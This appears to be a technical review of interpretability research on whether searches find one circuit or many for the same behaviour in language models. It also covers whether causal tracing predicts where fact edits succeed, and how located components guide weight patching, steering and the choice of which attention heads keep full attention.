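Suppose a model has 20 edges and a circuit uses ten of them. There are 184,756 such circuits. If the behaviour consists of two output numbers, and each is divided into 100 narrow intervals, there are only 10,000 possible pairs of intervals. On average, about 18 circuits must fall into each pair, and circuits in the same pair have almost the same output. In general, with E edges in the model and s in the circuit, two circuits must agree to within δ if

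number of ways to choose s edges from E > (2sB/δ + 1)^D

where 2sB/δ is rounded up, B is the largest effect of one edge on any output number, and D is the number of output numbers to match. If there are many more circuits than intervals, some that agree must also have few edges in common. And if the model's preferred answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences in output don't change the answer.

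The proof assumes that each edge has the same effect whichever other edges are present, and it leaves out normalisation. These simplifications are reasonable for small changes to a model, but the circuits here drop about 97% of the edges. The counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The proof assumes, without showing, that they stay close to the full model, so both could be wrong.

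D is also a problem, because each extra prompt adds at least one number to match. In the proof, each head and MLP block has one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. The right-hand side of the condition is at least 2^D, so the condition can't hold for 156 or more prompts. Alternative circuits may still exist when the condition fails, but the evidence for them in GPT-2 small has to come from the experiments.

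### Rare words and common words

When a search finds two different circuits for the same behaviour, the model may have two mechanisms for it, or the search may have described a single mechanism in two ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues designed the experiment behind their 75 Pythia circuits to distinguish these possibilities. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth condition that mixed them. For each condition, they ran ACDC three times on the same copying task, using new words each time.

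The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. The gap was small in all five models but larger than expected by chance. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently bigger. Someone comparing only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

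When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, most of the apparent specialisation disappeared. In the three models from 160M to 1B parameters, circuits from the two rarer bands were at least 91% accurate on the two more common ones, and at least 83% accurate in the other direction. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 92.1% from rare to common but 71.7% from common to rare. They attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others.

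Repeated runs on a single band varied almost as much as runs on different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs. The circuits still worked about as well on prompts from another run as on prompts from their own run.

These circuits also have a common core, but requiring edges to appear in every condition can miss much of it. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. Heads that attend to the previous token, which are part of the standard copying mechanism, were concentrated among the heads used in all conditions.

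Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that edges specific to one band help the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. But adding these edges closes the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, although the paper reports elsewhere that single-band edges add almost nothing. The tested edges therefore seem to include some that several bands share, which would help those bands too. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and the model gave the other prompt's answer as reliably across bands as within them. In most of the models, they made the swap at or near the last layer, where the stream already contains the answer, so the swap would work however the model had computed that answer.

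The method can detect a real difference, at least a large one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing, depending on a token at the start of the prompt. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on the later attention heads and recall on the later MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges and transferred almost perfectly between runs. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and their accuracy fell from 99.9% on their own rule to 57.7% on the other.

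A second experiment on subject-verb agreement gave much the same result as the copying task. Circuits transferred well between frequency bands, and only Pythia-410M showed a statistically significant advantage (1.9 percentage points) for a circuit's own band.

### One mechanism or several?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that many circuits can describe one mechanism, whereas Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms. On the second view, all of these mechanisms are active in normal operation, unlike backup mechanisms, which act only after part of the model is damaged.

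The two positions are closer than they sound, because Bayat Makou and colleagues don't rule out several mechanisms. They say their results show that the search is unstable and that different small subnetworks can carry out the same computation. They leave open whether the model also contains independent pathways, since answering that would require ablating several circuits.

One of Chen and colleagues' own measurements comes close to this test and is evidence against independent pathways. Circuit B can do IOI when everything else in the model is set to zero. Removing all of circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, so if B were a separate mechanism, the model should still do IOI fairly well. Instead, its accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the edges outside both circuits disrupt it.

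Some of the variety comes from the search alone. Chen and colleagues reran ACDC on IOI with the same model and threshold, changing only the order in which it visited heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, with 174 appearing in every run and 608 in at least one. When they used zeros as the replacement value, 302 edges appeared in every run and 6,951 in at least one.

Small changes to the prompts can also produce different circuits. Chen and colleagues found that EAP, which has no random element, selected different edges when only the names in the IOI sentences changed. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a second study by Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based scores vary greatly between inputs.

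### When one circuit hides two mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to find one circuit and assume that the model has one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately created this situation by mixing two tasks in one dataset. One task was addition, and the other was recalling which object is in which box after a description such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C."

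In Llama-3.1-8B, EAP-IG found circuits with 5% of the model's edges. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and box circuits fail on each other's prompts, so the two tasks seem to need different edges. But the mixed prompts give a single circuit that scores well on both tasks. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A researcher who saw only this circuit and its high scores would have no sign that it combines two mechanisms.

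The same thing could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example IOI with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. Four of those seven were pairs of IOI variants. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

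A failure in one direction is weak evidence of a different mechanism, because a harder variant may need everything an easier one needs and more. The seven failures in both directions are stronger evidence. Edge overlap predicted both kinds of failure poorly. Median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions, 55% for those that transferred in only one and 45% for those that transferred in neither.

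Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt separately, group prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per group. This separated different tasks completely and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs with no transfer. In four of these seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random. For the other pairs, grouping by score was not consistently better than grouping at random, so the groups are better treated as guesses to test.

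These results are compatible with the findings on word frequency, because replacing common words with rare ones leaves the steps of the copying task unchanged, while adding a third person to IOI may require an additional step. Even shared components may work differently from prompt to prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same IOI head can carry different signals in different sentence templates.

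### Claims that don't need a unique circuit

A location claim doesn't have to say that the located set is the only one. If other sets also pass a sufficiency test, the located set still passes it, and removing a particular component still lowers the metric by the same amount.

A single run of a search can't show that a set of components is *the* circuit for a behaviour, because that requires evidence that the alternatives fail. It also can't show that components outside the set are not involved. ACDC may leave an edge out of a circuit only because it tested that edge before an equivalent one, so a researcher who wants to exclude a component has to test that component.

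Even if the model fails without set A, a circuit that shares no components with A might still work in isolation. It could fail in the damaged model because other components oppose it. Showing that A is necessary would rule out such a circuit only if extra components never did harm, and the negative name movers show that they can.

Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. However, two circuits are known to make the same predictions only where researchers have compared them. Circuits A and B choose the same names on IOI prompts, but this doesn't show that they assign the same probabilities to other words.

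For researchers who want a stable set of edges, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most runs select. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Agreement between runs shows that the search is stable, but the runs may all find a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. For example, all 20 of Chen and colleagues' penalised IOI circuits contain the three edges through head 10.7. These edges may form a shortcut that works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

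## What a known location lets one predict or change

One reason to locate a behaviour is to change it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which restores clean activations after noise has hidden the subject of a sentence, to choose an MLP block in the middle layers, and they successfully edited facts by changing its weights. Many other studies have treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place. But it confirms the location only if the edit works better there than elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

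### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. They then edited the same fact at several different layers with ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, which makes a small change to one weight matrix in an MLP block. Each edit aimed at a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

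rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − its probability before) / (1 − its probability before)

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a large tracing effect at some layer should be easier to change at that layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

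These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest, and tracing had few failures to predict. A better test is whether the edit carries over to paraphrases of the prompt, because success there varied more. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of that variance, and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points. On a combined score that also counted whether similar facts stayed the same, a larger tracing effect was associated with slightly worse edits at most layers.

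The result held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, the cases in which knowing the location should have been most useful.

They then tried editing problems that resemble causal tracing more closely. They used ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over several layers), and fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on how far each weight could move. The table shows how much additional variance tracing explained beyond the choice of layer.

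| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance added by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a false answer | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 0 to 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0 to 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0 to 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer although noise hides the subject | 0.3 to 3.2 |

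Fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and the same goal as causal tracing, is the only editing problem where tracing results have a clear positive relation to editing success, mainly under fine-tuning. This relation has little practical use, because always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

### Why an edit can work in another layer

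Causal tracing measures which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, but a weight edit can succeed without touching the weights that produced those activations. Suppose the MLP blocks in layers 15 to 20 together add 4 to the logit of "Spain" relative to "Sweden". If an edit in layer 6 subtracts 10 from the relative logit by the end of the network, the difference becomes −6 and the model answers "Sweden", although the later blocks may still be adding 4.

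Hase and colleagues think ROME overrides stored facts in this way. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this idea, and they mention a difficulty with it. Swapping layers badly damages a transformer, so later layers must depend on receiving the right information at the right depth. Yet edits work over a wide range of depths.

Overriding could also explain why tracing was no better at predicting erasure. An edit can make "Spain" less likely by adding a signal against it while leaving the stored fact in place. Showing that a model has lost dangerous knowledge, and not just stopped expressing it, therefore requires a stricter test than a lower probability on the original prompt.

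This doesn't refute the original location claim, since restoring the middle-layer activations still brings back the right answer regardless of how weight edits turn out. Tracing was also useful for choosing the token position, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. But a successful edit at the traced layer adds little support for the location claim if the same edit works at almost every layer.

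Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and edits to MLP layers, so other ways of locating a behaviour may be better guides. Seth and colleagues cite later studies that used located components to make unlearning more robust, preserve it when developers store the weights at lower precision, and remove refusals by changing only the weights in a circuit. They point out that the refusal study used only one discovered circuit, so it can't show how much the outcome would change if another search found a different one.

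### Copying weights instead of activations

A component can matter because its own weights produce a signal or because it passes on a signal from earlier components. Activation patching doesn't distinguish these cases, since a late component's activation also reflects the outputs of earlier ones. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate them by copying one component's weights into a base model from a version of that model further trained to follow instructions. They give both models the same prompt and measure the effect of the copy with a recovery score, using the base model in place of the corrupted run and the instruction-trained model in place of the clean one.

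Suppose training changed an early neuron so that it responds to the instruction "write in capitals", and a later head, which training did not change, passes this response on. The table shows what copying from the trained model would do.

| Component | Copy its activation | Copy its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early neuron | Large effect | Large effect |
| Later head | Large effect | No effect |

Only the weight test singles out the neuron, but it locates what *training changed*, which may not be everything the trained model uses. If the base model already had a component that the behaviour needs, the two versions have the same weights there and the component scores zero. If the behaviour needs the changes that training made to both the neuron and the head, copying either one alone may do nothing, as when a researcher denoises one half of an AND circuit.

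Sun and colleagues tested three pairs of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on six instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas. Because a long response has no single logit difference, they found the direction that each instruction adds to the trained model's residual stream and measured how closely the stream pointed that way. For the other instructions in the benchmark, this direction was too weak to use.

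For the capital-letters instruction in the 3-billion-parameter model, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. The early neurons had strong effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons are the likely source of the signal and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

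As further evidence, they traced back from the 20 heads that ranked highest under activation patching to find the neurons that supply them. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the neurons traced from one head overlapped by 35% on average with those found by weight patching, and by 54% for the best-matching head. Some overlap is expected because both methods favor neurons whose weights changed a lot in training. Tracing back from randomly chosen heads would show how much of the overlap this explains.

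Weight patching is also slow. Testing every neuron took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, on three consumer GPUs. A gradient estimate took less than 30 seconds for each model. Its top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the true top 1,000 in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest.

Sun and colleagues copied the weights of only the top-scoring 5% of heads and neurons into a base model, which restored a substantial part of its ability to follow instructions. Components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching, as one would expect, since the test itself copies weights.

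For the other use, Sun and colleagues merged versions of Llama-2-13B that specialise in instructions, mathematics and code. For each component, the merged model took more from whichever specialist had the higher score there. This gave the best average over six benchmarks in three of four combinations. But the lead came entirely from the benchmark for following instructions, where the merged code and instruction model scored 54.0, compared with 40.3 for the next best method. In every combination, at least one rival method had a higher average on the other five benchmarks. Using the scores seems to preserve the ability to follow instructions during a merge, but it doesn't produce a better model overall.

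### Choosing heads to steer

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, but not its weights. This makes steering more like the experiments that locate components than editing is, so knowing a component's location should help more with steering than with editing. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) tested this in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, using three small models that answer questions about images and often confuse left with right or above with below.

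To find the heads, they used pairs of images with the same two objects in swapped positions, asked the same question about both, and patched each head from one run into the other. They ranked the heads by recovery score and mean-ablated them in that order until less than a tenth of the logit difference remained. This required ablating one head in Gemma, seven in Ministral and twelve in InternVL, at most about 1% of the heads in each model's language part. In random order, it required ablating 91, 208 and 576. The located heads are necessary but far from sufficient. Preserving more than half of the logit difference required keeping at least the top-ranked 71% of heads.

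Stöhr and colleagues then amplified whatever each located head was already signalling about position:

new output = h + α × ((h − μ) · v) v

Here h is the head's output, μ its average output, and v the direction of length 1 that separates, say, "left" from "right". With α at 2.75, the value used in the experiment, an output that is 0.2 towards "left" along v moves to 0.75. The control applied the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

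| Model | Accuracy without steering | Change with located heads (points) | Change with random heads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 69.4% | +7.9 | +0.1 |
| Ministral3-3B | 85.0% | +6.5 | −0.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 96.5% | +1.4 | −0.1 |

InternVL already answered every question correctly on most of the tests, so it had little room to improve. On photographs of objects above or below each other, where it made many mistakes, steering added 13.4 points.

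Knowing the location was not enough by itself to improve accuracy, though. An older method that adds a fixed vector to the output of these heads left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower on average. Amplification also did not help Gemma on questions about front and behind, where the model was guessing and the heads presumably had no clear signal to amplify.

Stöhr and colleagues conclude that researchers should select heads for steering based on their causal effect, not only on whether a probe can decode the answer from them. Their control doesn't quite test this, because it compares the located heads with random heads instead of heads a probe would have chosen. The random heads could also come from any layer, while the located heads are mostly in the middle and late layers. Random heads from the same layers would be a stricter control.

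Steering the located heads also lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on general questions about images. The loss was up to 4.4 points in InternVL and 4.0 in Ministral, although the average losses were below 2 points. Steering random heads hardly changed general performance on average, so the located heads probably do more than judge positions.

### Choosing heads to keep

Computation in standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs less computation because it compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory, but it is worse at retrieving exact details. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *HydraHead*, a version of Qwen3-1.7B in which a quarter of the 448 heads keep full attention and the rest become linear. They used patching to choose which heads would keep full attention.

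Tan and colleagues used test prompts that hid a fact, such as a number, in a long text and asked for it at the end. The corrupted prompt contained a different number of the same length. They patched each head while freezing the later attention outputs, so that backup heads couldn't compensate for the change, and then used path patching to find earlier heads that feed the important ones. Forty pairs of prompts were enough, eight for each of five retrieval tasks. Only 29 heads changed the metric by at least 1% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Removing the top few left the model unable to retrieve the number, while removing as many random heads had almost no effect.

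They then converted the model five times, keeping a different set of heads each time, trained each version the same way, and tested retrieval. The "multi-key" tests are harder because the text contains several similar items.

| Heads that keep full attention | Single-key, 16K–32K tokens | Single-key, 64K–256K | Multi-key, 16K–32K | Multi-key, 64K–256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% | 27.4% | 13.7% |
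| Random within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% | 17.4% |
| Random across the network | 59.4% | 33.0% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Highest-scoring within each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% | 35.1% | 16.0% |
| Highest-scoring across the network | 98.7% | 81.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |

Choosing the highest-scoring heads across the whole network gave the best results on all four tests, by a wide margin on the longest texts. This is a stronger result than a second ablation would be, because the heads' location predicted how well a *retrained* model would work. The prediction also held for texts up to 64 times as long as the 4,000-token prompts used to find the heads. However, the tasks were of the same kind, so the table doesn't show that these heads are the right ones to keep for other uses of a long text.

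The comparison within layers suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing the right layers. When every layer had to keep the same number of heads, the highest-scoring heads beat random ones on the shorter texts but not on the longer ones. The missing control is a random set with the same number of heads in each layer as the best set. If it did nearly as well, exactly which heads keep full attention would matter less than which layers they are in.

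Tan and colleagues also tried keeping full attention in only one head in eight. When they chose heads strictly by score, the result on the single-key tests with the longest texts fell from 81.7% to 58.1%. When they kept at least one full-attention head in every layer and chose the rest by score, the result was 81.0%. Some low-scoring heads were evidently worth keeping. The scores came from patching heads in the original model, where every other head still had full attention, so they may poorly predict what a head contributes once most of the others have lost it.
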